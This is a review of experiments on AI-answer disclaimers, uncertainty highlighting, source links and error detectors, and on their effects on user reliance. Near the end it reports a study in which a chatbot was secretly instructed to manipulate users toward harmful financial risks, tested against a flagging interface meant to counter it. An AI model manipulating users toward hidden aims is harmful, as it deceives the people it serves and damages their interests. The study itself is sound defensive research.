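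Lin and Zhang's *Visible sources and invisible risks*, a 2026 article in the *Journal of Science Communication*, tested a warning label on AI-generated posts. The study showed 433 people in China eight short posts about food safety and disease prevention, in the style of the social network Weibo. GPT-4 wrote the posts, four of them accurate and four based on rumours that experts had debunked. Some posts, chosen at random, carried a red notice saying that the content "was detected as being generated by AI". People rated each post's credibility from 1 to 5.

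The notice lowered the credibility of accurate posts by about 0.2 points and raised that of misleading posts by about 0.7. People rated the accurate posts roughly 0.8 points higher than the misleading ones without the notice, but rated both about the same when it was shown. The label was meant to make readers more careful, but it seems to have removed most of their ability to tell the posts apart.

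Lin and Zhang suggest that the label made false but factual-sounding claims seem objective and removed the sense of human expertise behind the accurate explanations. They also suggest that favourable attitudes to AI in China may have contributed. They didn't test either explanation, and another Chinese experiment only partly fits the second. In *See, trust, and interact*, Chen, Lai and colleagues (2026) showed posts with and without AI labels to 60 high school students in Henan. A simple label increased the students' trust in AI accounts that replied to comments but reduced their trust in news posts.

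The increase in the credibility of false posts needs to be replicated before anyone designs a product around it. The finding is based on eight posts, and the American and British experiments found that AI labels either lowered belief in false claims or did not change it. The drop in the credibility of accurate content is much better supported, since Altay and Gilardi also found it.

### What carries over to AI answers

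Labeling a chatbot's answer as AI-written gives the user little new information, because the user already knows that AI wrote it. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues in which people read Airbnb hosts' profiles, all written by humans. Telling people that AI had written a profile reduced their trust in the host only when they thought they were seeing a mixture of human and AI profiles. A chatbot's answers all come from AI, but the label could matter more once the user pastes an answer into an email or report that somebody else reads.

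The effect on unlabelled items is more likely to carry over to AI output, at least for targeted flags. Users can draw a conclusion from a missing flag only if they know that the product flags some answers, so the effect may grow as they see more flags and come to rely on the absence of one. A general disclaimer avoids this problem because it applies to every answer.

AI tools could mark the answers that have passed a check, as the legal research tool Vaquill does with its "verified" label. A similar remedy worked for headlines, and the label would also show readers which answers the system has checked. But the "TRUE" stamps in the headline experiment were always correct, and they made people somewhat more willing to share the headlines (46.0%, compared with 40.9% without labels). An automatic checker will sometimes verify a wrong answer, and the label would then make people more willing to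 share that answer too.

The comparison with news feeds is weakest on what people do after they doubt a claim. Someone scrolling through a feed didn't ask for any particular headline, often already has an opinion about it, and loses nothing by moving on. A chatbot user has usually asked a question because they don't know the answer and need it. The parent with the feverish child could scroll past a stranger's post that gave the dose as 5 millilitres and carried a warning label. When the chatbot gives the same number in reply to their question, they still have to decide how much medicine to give.

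## Do general disclaimers on AI answers change what users do?

In most trials so far, a general disclaimer made no measurable difference to what people did with an AI answer. One trial found an improvement, but only on one of its two tasks. These trials were mostly small and brief, so they could have missed a modest benefit, and they provide little evidence about how people treat a disclaimer they have already seen many times.

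### Telling caution from judgement

A disclaimer can make people warier of a chatbot without making them better at telling its good advice from its bad. Suppose people follow 60% of the good advice and 40% of the bad when there is no disclaimer, but 45% of the good and 30% of the bad when there is one. They make fewer mistakes by trusting the chatbot, but they also follow less of its good advice, since both rates fall by a quarter.

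Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, used three measures that separate these effects. Participants answered a question alone, then saw a chatbot's advice and answered again. The researchers counted only the cases where the first answer differed from the advice, since a person who already agrees with the chatbot has no decision to make. Advice was good if following it would have improved the person's answer. The measures are:

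- share of good advice followed = good advice followed / all good advice
- share of bad advice rejected = bad advice rejected / all bad advice
- appropriate reliance ratio = share of good advice followed / share of bad advice followed

A ratio of 1 means people follow good and bad advice equally often, as they would by tossing a coin. In the example above, the ratio is 60/40 = 1.5 without the disclaimer and 45/30 = 1.5 with it.

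The ratio can also mislead because it ignores how much good advice people reject. Someone who followed only 10% of good advice and 5% of bad advice would score 2, which looks better than 1.5. The harm from rejecting good advice depends on how often the chatbot is right. If it is right in half of the cases where people first disagree with it, the people in the example choose correctly 60% of the time without the disclaimer and 57.5% with it. If it is right in 90% of those cases, the disclaimer lowers their success rate from 60% to 47.5%. A disclaimer that seems nearly harmless in an experiment where the chatbot is often wrong could therefore cause many more wrong choices when the chatbot is usually right.

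### Law-school questions and jars of beans

Bo and colleagues recruited 400 Americans online. Each person answered two difficult logic questions from the LSAT, the American law-school entrance test, and estimated from photographs how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars. The researchers offered them advice that OpenAI's GPT-4o had generated beforehand, and about half of it was bad. About 100 people saw only the advice. Another group saw the same advice followed by a reminder to verify it, because the chatbot might not know their full situation. The remaining participants tried two other designs.

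An estimate can move part of the way towards the advice, so the researchers analysed the jar task with three definitions of following it.

| Task and definition of following | Good advice followed, without → with disclaimer | Bad advice rejected, without → with disclaimer | Ratio, without → with disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSAT: switching to the advised option | 66% → 71% | 44% → 56% | 1.17 → 1.62 |
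| Jars: any real movement towards the advice | 91% → 91% | 15% → 22% | 1.07 → 1.17 |
| Jars: more than halfway | 80% → 74% | 39% → 47% | 1.32 → 1.38 |
| Jars: practically all the way | 47% → 39% | 68% → 79% | 1.45 → 1.91 |

On the LSAT questions, people shown the disclaimer rejected more of the bad advice without rejecting more of the good, and the improvement in the ratio was statistically significant (p = 0.04). On the jar task, no change in the ratio was statistically significant. By the strictest definition, people shown the disclaimer were significantly less likely to adopt a bad estimate outright. They also adopted fewer good estimates, but that drop could be due to chance.

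The LSAT result is encouraging, but the evidence for it is weak. The researchers compared the ratio with the plain-advice group twelve times, across three designs and four rows like those in the table, and only this comparison reached significance. With that many comparisons, one could easily reach significance by luck. The disclaimer also didn't significantly increase the number of correct final answers. Each group had roughly 65 cases in which a person began with a wrong LSAT answer and received good advice, which is too few to rule out that the disclaimer reduced the use of good advice by several points.

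One other result does support the idea that the disclaimer helped people judge the advice. When people in the disclaimer group took the chatbot's advice on an LSAT question, their confidence rose less if the advice was bad than if it was good. No other group showed a significant difference in that direction. Across all the groups, people's confidence on the LSAT questions rose more after a wrong decision about the advice than after a right one.

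The reminder told people to verify the advice, but the researchers had asked them not to consult outside sources, so they could only think again. That may explain why the results differed between the two tasks, since people can check a logical argument by rereading it but can't see the beans hidden in the middle of a jar by looking at the photograph again.

Everyday chatbot use also lacks some of the things that made participants careful in this study. They had to commit to an answer before seeing the advice, which Bo and colleagues acknowledge can itself make people think harder, and they could earn a small bonus for being right. The reminder was also part of the chatbot's reply and written in the first person, so it resembled "I am not a doctor" more than the grey line at the edge of the screen.

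Each person saw only four answers, too few for the reminder to lose its effect as the unchanging warning in the app store did. Bo and colleagues expected the reminder to lose its effect with longer use, and thought it would work best for new users or for products people use only occasionally, such as a tutoring chatbot.

### Medical students and an ambiguous diagnosis

Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested the wording of ChatGPT's own warning on 186 fourth-year medical students. Each student read three cases and chose between two diagnoses. They then received feedback, presented as ChatGPT's, that argued for the diagnosis they had rejected. Half of the students saw a prominent warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes and that they should check important information.

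The students changed their diagnosis in 15.9% of cases with the warning and 15.3% without it. The title calls this a failure, but the trial was too small to support that conclusion. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.46 to 2.59. If the rate without the warning is 15.3%, this interval is compatible with a true rate of about 8% to 32% with it, so the warning could have halved the number of changes or doubled it.

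The trial also can't show whether the warning improved anyone's judgement. The researchers wrote each case to include signs of both diagnoses, so a student who changed their mind was no more mistaken than one who didn't. Bo's measures can't be used here because they only work when the advice is clearly good or bad.

The students gave ChatGPT's opinion about half the weight that people in earlier experiments gave to advice. Kıyak and colleagues suggest that the students already trusted ChatGPT so little that a warning could hardly lower its influence further. That is plausible for people with four years of medical training who have just made their own diagnosis. The parent with the ibuprofen has no such training and no dose in mind, and so could rely much more on the chatbot.

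Although the warning didn't change the students' choices, it may have led some to argue with ChatGPT's advice. Among those who kept their diagnosis, 60% of the warned group explained why they disagreed with ChatGPT, compared with 51% of the others. The difference just missed statistical significance (p = 0.059).

### A disclaimer after a misleading article

People who haven't formed an opinion may be easier to mislead. In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025) chose trickle-down economics, a subject that most people have heard of but know little about. It is the idea that tax cuts for companies and the rich eventually benefit everyone. The researchers had ChatGPT write a one-sided article in favour of it, edited the text, and gave it to most of their 603 American participants. A control group read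 about a retired radio host.

Participants then rated their agreement with seven statements about the theory. The misleading article increased agreement, and showing ChatGPT's own disclaimer after the article didn't significantly reduce that effect. A small sample can produce this result even when a warning works, so the researchers also compared how likely the data were if the disclaimer had an effect and if it had none. The data were nearly six times as likely if it had none. This is better evidence that a disclaimer failed than the medical trial provides, but it comes from one article and one showing of the disclaimer.

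Before reading the article, another group read a 174-word passage explaining that AI systems can reproduce human biases and invent false claims. The passage lowered their trust in AI-generated information, but the article influenced them about as much as people who hadn't read the passage. In Blanchard and colleagues' terms, their scepticism increased but their reliance stayed about the same. Spearing and colleagues suspect that these readers doubted the article but didn't know enough economics to see what was wrong with it.

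A second experiment, with 620 people, supports that interpretation. This time, some participants read a 77-word correction after the article. It said that fact-checkers had found some of the arguments misleading and summarised the main criticisms of the theory. The correction reduced the article's influence. When participants were also given an explanation of AI's weaknesses before the article, the researchers could no longer detect any influence, but the correction alone didn't do significantly better than the explanation alone.

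A chatbot company can't attach such a correction to every wrong answer, because someone first has to find out that the answer is wrong and why. Companies use general disclaimers largely because they don't know which answers are wrong.

### Pop-ups that writers had to acknowledge

A box that users have to dismiss is harder to overlook than a line of text beneath an answer. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, tested such a box on people who were using AI to express their political views. In their main study, 1,501 people in the UK wrote short opinion paragraphs, and an AI model produced another version of each, which the writers could edit until it reflected their opinion. Other people, who didn't know who or what had written the paragraphs, judged the writers to be more confident and more politically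 extreme when AI had helped. Most writers disliked the idea of seeming more extreme, but they preferred the AI version to their own 63% of the time.

The earlier writers may not have known about the effect, so the researchers recruited another 669 and showed most of them a pop-up. They had to acknowledge it before editing the AI paragraph and again before choosing between the two versions. Depending on their group, they read that AI tends to make people's opinions seem more extreme and less open to change, that it tends to make people's writing clearer and more relevant, or both.

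Writers who saw no pop-up edited 23.1% of the AI paragraphs and preferred the AI version 57.8% of the time. None of the pop-ups significantly changed either figure. Röttger and colleagues conclude that ignorance is unlikely to explain why people accept the distortion, and that they may accept it in exchange for clearer writing.

That interpretation is reasonable, but other explanations are possible. A writer may believe that AI tends to exaggerate and still not notice which sentence in a given paragraph is exaggerated. The pop-up was more specific than "AI can make mistakes" because it named the kind of problem, but it didn't identify the exaggerated words. Some writers may also have closed it without reading it, as Chrome users probably did with extra confirmation steps. Nobody's reputation depended on these paragraphs, as it might on a letter to an employer.

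Changing the product reduced exaggeration more than warning users did. In a further study, the researchers had the AI generate several versions of each paragraph and used trained models to pick the one that best preserved the strength of the writer's own position. This cut the exaggeration from 7.4 points to 3.4 on a 100-point scale. But writers then preferred the AI version 48.8% of the time, compared with 58.9% without the change. A company that made this change might lose some customers, whereas a pop-up would probably cost it little but leave the exaggeration unchanged.

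### Do disclaimers change what people believe?

A general disclaimer may not change how much people believe an answer. In an online experiment in Germany, 508 people read a conversation in which a chatbot discussed nanoparticles in sunscreen. Half of them first learned that the chatbot's data came from unknown sources and might be of poor quality. This had no significant effect on how credible they found the information or how trustworthy they found the chatbot. They rated the chatbot as slightly less objective, but the difference was smaller than the minimum the researchers had decided in advance would matter. People's ratings were much more strongly related to their existing attitudes to chatbots than to the disclaimer.

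More than half of the participants failed a question about whether they had received information on the chatbot's data sources. This suggests that many didn't notice it, but excluding those who failed didn't change the results much. The chatbot's information about sunscreen was also correct, so if the disclaimer had lowered the chatbot's credibility, people would have judged that conversation less accurately.

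Some disclaimers may make a text more believable. Lermann Henestrosa and Kimmerle (2025), in *Always Check Important Information!*, ran three experiments on scientific information from AI. In the third, a basic disclaimer made no difference. Disclaimers that described AI's strengths raised the text's credibility, and so did those that described its limitations.

One possible reason is that readers take an admission of weakness as a sign of honesty. A respondent to the survey in *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) said that the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limits, which increased their confidence in it. The survey is weak evidence, however. Its 52 respondents rated how much the disclaimer on each text had influenced them on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was between 3.23 and 3.40 for texts with a disclaimer and 3.12 for texts without one. Because respondents reported moderate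 influence even when there was no disclaimer, the ratings are a poor measure of its effect.

The honesty effect is still worth testing properly because, if it is real, a more candid disclaimer could increase overreliance. The evidence so far is mixed. A more elaborate set of cues slightly lowered trust in the AI among older people in China.

### Do people intend to check?

Most of these experiments tested whether a disclaimer makes people rely less on an answer, but "check important info" is meant to make them check it. Bo's participants weren't supposed to look anything up, and the medical cases were deliberately ambiguous. A disclaimer that would lead people to find a better source could therefore have looked ineffective in either trial.

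In *Effects of a Safety User Interface Bundle on Verification Intentions*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked directly about checking. They showed 200 Chinese adults aged 60 or over screenshots of two chatbot answers, one about a service or travel decision and one about sleep and tiredness. Half of the participants saw each answer with labels such as "authoritative source A" and a short panel containing a warning that the answer might be incomplete or unsuitable for them, and advice to check reliable sources and consult a professional where appropriate.

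People who saw these additions reported a stronger intention to verify the answers, averaging 4.72 on a 7-point scale compared with 4.41 in the other group. The difference is about half a standard deviation, a moderate effect. Both groups reported about the same intention to rely on the answers.

It is hard to know how many of the people who said they planned to check would do so outside the survey. The panel recommended checking, and the next questions asked people whether they planned to, so some may have given the answer that seemed expected. The researchers also offered everyone a button that opened a little more information about sources. In the group with the extra cues, 42% opened it, compared with 27% of the others, but the gap could have been due to chance once the researchers adjusted for differences between the groups. Clicking a button is also much easier than phoning a pharmacist,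 so people who did the first might not do the second.

The study also can't show which addition mattered, since everyone saw both or neither. The source labels are the more worrying addition. They were deliberately generic and didn't refer to real documents, but a user who saw "authoritative source A" under an answer might well assume that someone had consulted an authoritative source. In a real product, such a label could reassure people about an answer that nobody had checked.

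Users seem to prefer disclaimers that tell them what to do. Most respondents to the survey in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) already knew that AI makes mistakes. They gave low marks to phrases such as "AI can make mistakes" and preferred instructions such as "double-check for accuracy". The survey report advises companies not to repeat the same vague statement with every prompt, which is sensible advice for avoiding irritation. But respondents were only rating the wording, and people don't necessarily follow the instruction they like best. ChatGPT's disclaimer already includes an instruction to check, and it made no detectable difference in the medical trial or the economics experiment.

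### Is the evidence as negative as it looks?

In their June 2026 review, Blanchard and colleagues conclude that general warnings have the "weakest and most mixed effects" of the measures they examined. They think warnings and labels alone are unlikely to make people sceptical of an AI adviser or lead them to rely on it appropriately. They expect better results from designs that point out the riskier content and make it easier to check.

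The review's overall judgement is fair, but in places it is harsher on disclaimers than the trial results support. It describes Bo's experiment as the most direct evidence that warnings change awareness more readily than behaviour, but doesn't mention that the disclaimer improved the ratio on the LSAT task, which was a change in behaviour. For Spearing's work, it relies on the passage about AI's weaknesses, which was much longer than a normal disclaimer and came before the article. The actual disclaimer was a different treatment, but it did no better, so the conclusion still holds. The review also reports the medical students' result without its wide margin of error.

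Larger trials would help detect small effects. Suppose people follow 50% of bad advice and a disclaimer reduces that to 45%. If each person made one decision, a trial would need nearly 1,600 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. The largest groups described here had about 250 people. With hundreds of millions of users, a five-point reduction would easily justify a one-line disclaimer, as long as it didn't also lead people to reject good advice.

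Even a large trial would overestimate a disclaimer's effect on regular users if it showed each person only a handful of answers, because participants wouldn't yet have learned to ignore the disclaimer. A company could run a better trial by hiding the disclaimer from a random share of new users for several months and recording how often each group opened sources or corrected an answer. The trial would need to include some questions with known answers to test whether any extra checking caught errors.

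### The disappearing medical caveat

Developers have meanwhile let caveats on health answers almost disappear. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025), the study of 500 health questions mentioned earlier, found that the share of answers with a caveat fell from 26.3% for the model released in 2022 to 12.4% for models from 2023, 7.5% for models from 2024 and 0.97% for models from 2025.

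The yearly averages mix different companies, and the 2022 figure comes from a single model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. But the rate also fell among OpenAI's own models, from 26.3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 16.5% for GPT-4 and zero for GPT-4.5. The researchers used the programming interface rather than the consumer apps, so their count leaves out the notices that apps still display around the answer. In practice, the warning has moved from the reply to the edge of the screen, where it is easier to overlook.

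The parent asking about ibuprofen would hardly have noticed the change, because even in 2022 the caveat appeared in only 0.3% of answers about medication safety and drug interactions, compared with 80.7% of answers about mental health. Medication had the lowest rate of any subject, although it is one of the subjects where a wrong number can do the most immediate harm.

Sharma and colleagues also asked models to interpret 1,500 medical images, and reported that caveats fell from 19.6% of answers in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The second figure is hard to reconcile with their own results for individual models. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, a 2025 model, still gave a caveat for 68.8% of chest X-rays and more than a quarter of the other images. If the four 2025 models are weighted equally, the average is about 10%, which is still a decline but a much smaller one.

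Models that interpreted the images more accurately tended to give fewer disclaimers. Sharma and colleagues consider this dangerous, because even an accurate model can't replace a doctor, and they want a disclaimer on every medical answer. The trials of general disclaimers give little reason to expect that this would have much effect.

The old caveats at least varied with the case. Models added them significantly more often to images showing signs of cancer or pneumonia than to those with normal or benign findings. GPT-4 Turbo gave one for 34% of mammograms overall but 52% of the most suspicious. These caveats reflect the seriousness of the finding rather than the model's chance of being wrong, but they direct attention to the cases where a mistake matters most. Sharma and colleagues want future disclaimers to adapt to the severity of the case, which is better than putting the same sentence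 on every answer.

The decline hasn't been uniform. *Comparing AI Chatbots to Live Practitioners of Homeopathy* reports that several chatbots often gave medical disclaimers when researchers asked them for homeopathic remedies. The disclaimers varied between products and over time, apparently because the companies had changed their software and not because some complaints were more serious than others. Users would have had trouble learning anything from when a disclaimer appeared.

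### Reminders that a chatbot isn't human

Although developers have dropped one repeated message, lawmakers have begun to require another for companion chatbots, which people use for conversation, friendship or romance. New York's law, as enacted in 2025, requires companies to tell users that they aren't communicating with a human, both at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours if it continues. The opening notice need not appear more than once a day. California's law, signed the same year, requires a notice if a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break.

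These reminders are general disclaimers in that they don't depend on what the chatbot has just said. But they appear much less often than the notice under every ChatGPT answer, so habituation would take far longer to build up. Under New York's rule, someone who talked to a companion chatbot for seven hours would see three reminders.

A bigger problem may be that many users of AI companions don't need the reminder, because they already know they are talking to software. The public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and the media researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo argued in 2026 that mandatory reminders could harm some of the people they are meant to protect. Some users confide in a companion because it is software and won't judge them or gossip. For a lonely person, a reminder that their main source of comfort isn't human could make the loneliness worse.

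This is an argument about a risk, not a measurement of one. A reminder could still help someone who has become confused about what the chatbot is, or a child who never quite understood it. It could also interrupt a very long session, so California's instruction to take a break may be useful even if the user learns nothing from the rest of the message. To find out, researchers would have to compare users' distress and time spent with and without the reminders, and analyze the most isolated users separately.

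## Do warnings on particular answers work better than general ones?

Flags on particular answers have done better than general disclaimers in some experiments, mainly when they marked a specific detail that people could easily check. Red highlighting on doubtful numbers more than doubled the share of people who chose correctly after an AI search tool gave them a wrong figure. But flags can help only if the system flags the answers that are wrong, and the available methods miss many errors, especially those a model makes consistently.

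### How a system chooses what to flag

The method that takes the least extra computation uses probabilities the model already calculates. A language model writes its answer in short pieces called tokens, and before choosing each one it calculates a probability for every candidate. If the "5" in "5 millilitres" had a probability of 0.95, no other candidate was close. If the probability was 0.4, a product could highlight the number.

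Token probabilities also reflect choices of wording. A model may give "about" and "roughly" similar probabilities even when every likely answer contains the same dose. Bo and colleagues point out that readers need to know this kind of highlighting shows uncertainty about words rather than meaning.

Semantic entropy compares meanings instead. The system asks the model the same question several times, groups the answers that mean the same thing, and measures how widely they are spread. In a simple version, the formula is:

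semantic entropy = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

Here pₖ is the share of answers in group k. If all ten answers give 5 millilitres, the entropy is zero. If seven give 5 millilitres and three give 2.5, it is 0.61, and an even split gives 0.69. A product can flag an answer when the entropy exceeds a chosen threshold. This catches guesses that change from one attempt to the next, but the company has to pay for every repeated answer.

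A second model can also check the answer against outside sources. *Mycelium* (2026) describes detectors that judge a whole answer, verify each claim, or mark the exact words at fault. Checking against sources can catch an error that the first model would repeat every time, but it depends on finding the right source. A checker that missed the word "drops" in the ibuprofen question could find the same wrong chart as the parent did and mark the answer as supported.

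Detectors often mark the wrong amount of text. In *SHAM-Bench* (2026), a detector's highlights ran over by an average of 23 words when they were too long and fell short by 31 when they were too short. The extra words may cover a whole sentence when only one number is wrong. The detector was better at detecting errors than at marking their extent. It marked at least part of 74.9% of the 10,066 passages that people had labelled false or unsupported. Another model, GPT-5.4, reviewed the passages it had missed and classified 64% of them as mistakes by the human labellers. If that is right, the detector missed only about one real error in ten.

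Companies can also train a detector on examples of known errors. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) reports that this training helps the detector recognise familiar patterns but doesn't carry over reliably to new kinds of data. That is a serious weakness in a detector for a chatbot that answers questions on any subject.

### Errors that a model makes with confidence

Researchers often rate a confidence score by its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and ranking every right answer above every wrong one gives 1. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, reviewed published results for factual questions and found most AUROCs between 0.70 and 0.85. Semantic entropy averaged 0.79 over 30 combinations of model and task.

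With figures like these, a system must treat many correct answers as suspect to catch most of the wrong ones. Yona and colleagues simulated a model that got 25% of its answers wrong and had an AUROC of 0.71. To reduce the errors to 5%, it had to withhold 52% of its correct answers. With an AUROC of 0.85, it still had to withhold about 28%. A product that flagged those answers instead of withholding them would put warnings on about a quarter to a half of its correct answers.

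A confidence score can be accurate on average but useless for choosing which answers to flag. If a model is right 60% of the time and reports 60% confidence in every answer, its scores don't distinguish one answer from another. Yona and colleagues make the same objection to a model that hedges every answer, which is in effect a general disclaimer.

Some errors barely affect any of these scores. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) examines errors that come from coincidental patterns in training data, such as a link between people's names and their nationalities. A model that has learned to infer nationality from a surname may give the same wrong answer every time and assign it a high probability. Asking it ten times then produces ten matching answers and a semantic entropy of zero. Methods that use the model's internal activity to detect errors also work poorly in these cases.

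Yona and colleagues therefore propose that "I'm uncertain" should mean only that the model would probably give a different answer if asked again. A company can test whether its model meets that standard without knowing the right answers. But users would have to understand that a confident answer is one the model would repeat, and that it could still be wrong.

### Highlighting a doubtful number

*Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2023) reports the most encouraging experiment on flags. Participants had to choose which of two SUVs had more cargo space relative to its length. In the paper's first experiment, with 90 people, the AI search tool tended to give the Toyota 4Runner's cargo space with the back seats up instead of folded down. On that question, 47% of those using the tool chose correctly, compared with 93% of those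 using an ordinary search engine.

In the second experiment, 120 people used an AI search tool to make three comparisons. For some, the tool highlighted a measurement in red if its token probability was 50% or less. Others also saw the remaining measurements highlighted in green, and a control group saw plain text. The first two comparisons were routine, and all the groups did well on them. On the third, where the tool's first answer was often wrong, 26% of the control group chose correctly, compared with 53% of those who saw only red highlights and 58% of those who saw both colours.

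People with highlighting did better because they asked follow-up questions. Among those in this group who began by asking for the full comparison, 5 of 24 asked a useful follow-up question on the second task and 15 of 31 did so on the third. In the control group, 2 of 19 did so on each task. So highlighting increased checking mainly where there was something to find.

The design made the highlighting look more effective than it would be in practice. The researchers chose a question on which the tool's errors came with low confidence. They also gave the tool the correct measurements for every query except the first one on the third task, so anyone who asked again got the right figures, whereas a real chatbot might repeat its mistake.

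Highlighting did less in Bo and colleagues' experiment with law-school questions and jars of beans. It reduced reliance on the chatbot but didn't significantly improve people's ability to tell good advice from bad. Those participants couldn't look anything up, and it's less obvious how to check a red word in the middle of a logical argument than a red number. For computer code, Bo and colleagues mention the alternative of highlighting the parts a programmer is likely to edit, which may be easier to interpret.

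### Putting the doubt into words

A model can also state its uncertainty in the answer itself, and the wording strongly affects whether people rely on it. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people could accept a model's answer to a trivia question or look it up. They accepted 0% to 8% of answers that began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, maybe it's", and 84% to 96% of those that began with phrases such as "I'm sure it's".

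Putting the phrase in the first person made little difference. People accepted 4% of answers after "It's impossible to say for sure, maybe it's", the same as after "I'm not sure, maybe it's". They accepted 92% after "With high certainty it's", the same as after "I'm quite sure it's". These percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 responses per phrase, so the test could have missed a modest difference.

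A strong reaction to a hedge is useful only if the hedge appears on answers that warrant doubt. In an experiment in *I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024), 404 people answered medical questions, some with help from an AI search engine. The paper reports that first-person hedges made people less confident in the system, less likely to agree with it, and more likely to answer correctly. But Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) note in *The Decision to Verify* that people with the AI were still less accurate overall than those who worked without it.

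Without such wording, people are poor at judging which answers to doubt. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to judge how likely each of 40 AI answers was to be right. The models' own confidence scores distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78. People who read the models' ordinary explanations reached only about 0.59 to 0.60, not much better than guessing. Longer explanations made people more confident without improving their judgement.

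The researchers then tested explanations that began with wording such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". People were more confident in the answers when the wording was more confident. To estimate the effect of wording that reflected the model's real confidence, the researchers kept only the trials in which the two happened to match. In those trials, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. However, nobody used a chatbot whose wording matched its confidence throughout, so this result is only a simulation.

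The matched wording helped participants judge the AI's answers, but it left the accuracy of their own answers to the multiple-choice questions unchanged. They had little specialist knowledge, so even when they correctly doubted an answer, they had nothing better to replace it with. Across the multiple-choice experiments, people who overruled the model were right 33% of the time, while the model's answers to those questions were right 39% of the time. The parent with the ibuprofen would have the same problem if the chatbot said only "I am not sure it's 5 millilitres".

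### Making an answer easier to check

Links to sources can give readers information that a hedge leaves out. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people eight difficult factual questions and an AI answer to each. Half of the answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, three links to sources, both, or neither.

| What came with the AI answer | People who were right when the AI was right | People who were right when the AI was wrong |
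|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Explanations made people agree with the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. Sources helped in both cases, which is unusual among the cues in this section. Many of the others reduce reliance on bad answers by making people more doubtful of every answer.

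Sources helped even though 189 of the 308 participants never clicked a link. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a source got the question right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't open them. Part of that gap may be due to other differences between people who click and people who don't. Although the sources were real and mostly accurate, people who opened one still got the answer wrong nearly two thirds of the time. The researchers warn that poor or fabricated sources could do harm by making a wrong answer more credible.

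Some of the wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when it was consistent. Only three questions had contradictory explanations, and those questions may have differed in other ways. Still, Kim and colleagues reasonably suggest that software could find contradictions and highlight them. Readers could then check the point without a second source.

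Easy access to sources doesn't ensure that people check the answers that need it. Yazan and colleagues gave 199 people six questions, a chatbot that was wrong on half of them, and a button that opened a web search. A browser extension recorded the pages people visited. The study detected no difference in how often people looked elsewhere when the chatbot was right and when it was wrong. Checking depended mainly on the person. Eighty-two people consulted ordinary websites on every question, while 63 never did.

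A good flag could prompt the people who never check to do so occasionally, and save effort for those who check everything. But Yazan and colleagues didn't test flags, so we don't know whether either group would change its habits. Their results also suggest that checking may not be enough. People who visited a larger number of ordinary websites were no more likely to be right, perhaps because the researchers had chosen questions on which search results were confusing or contradictory. People who consulted another AI source did tend to be more accurate overall.

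The chatbot's tone also mattered. Half of the participants got a warm version that opened with "Amazing question!" and used emojis. Their odds of agreeing with a wrong answer were about twice those of people who got the neutral version. The estimated effect on right answers was nearly as large but just missed statistical significance, so warmth may make people more likely to agree with any answer. Either way, a very friendly tone may offset some of the benefit of adding flags.

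### Describing where a model fails

A company may know that its model tends to make a certain kind of mistake without being able to detect each instance. It could warn parents, for example, that the chatbot often confuses infant drops with the children's liquid. Such a warning is more specific than a general disclaimer and doesn't require the company to judge each answer.

Cabrera et al. (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior*, tested such descriptions in three kinds of task and found that they could make people working with AI significantly more accurate. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, people overruled the AI only inconsistently in the cases where it was known to fail. In a task involving reviews, they may have known that the AI was probably wrong but not what to do about it.

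Much of the improvement came from people relying more on the AI when no description appeared. This resembles the extra trust readers gave to headlines without a label. The extra reliance helped here, but it could do harm if the company's list of known failures leaves out an important one. The parent might read a warning about drops and liquids, decide it doesn't apply to suppositories, and trust a wrong dose for those.

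### Flags on manipulation

Flags can also mark persuasive tactics in an answer. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) had 488 people ask a chatbot for advice on subjects such as managing money. The researchers had secretly instructed the chatbot to steer people towards a harmful goal, such as taking large financial risks.

For 238 of these people, an interface called DISARM interrupted after the third reply with a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. It also put a small tag under each manipulative reply, naming the pressure as emotional, cognitive or social. They could open the reply to see the manipulative phrase highlighted, with an explanation of the tactic and the hidden aim it might serve.

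Participants rated their belief in a relevant statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Belief moved 15.3 points in the direction the chatbot was pushing among people with an ordinary chat window and 3.3 points among those with DISARM, a reduction of 78%. DISARM also reduced participants' intention to act on the advice, though by less than it reduced their trust in the chatbot's motives.

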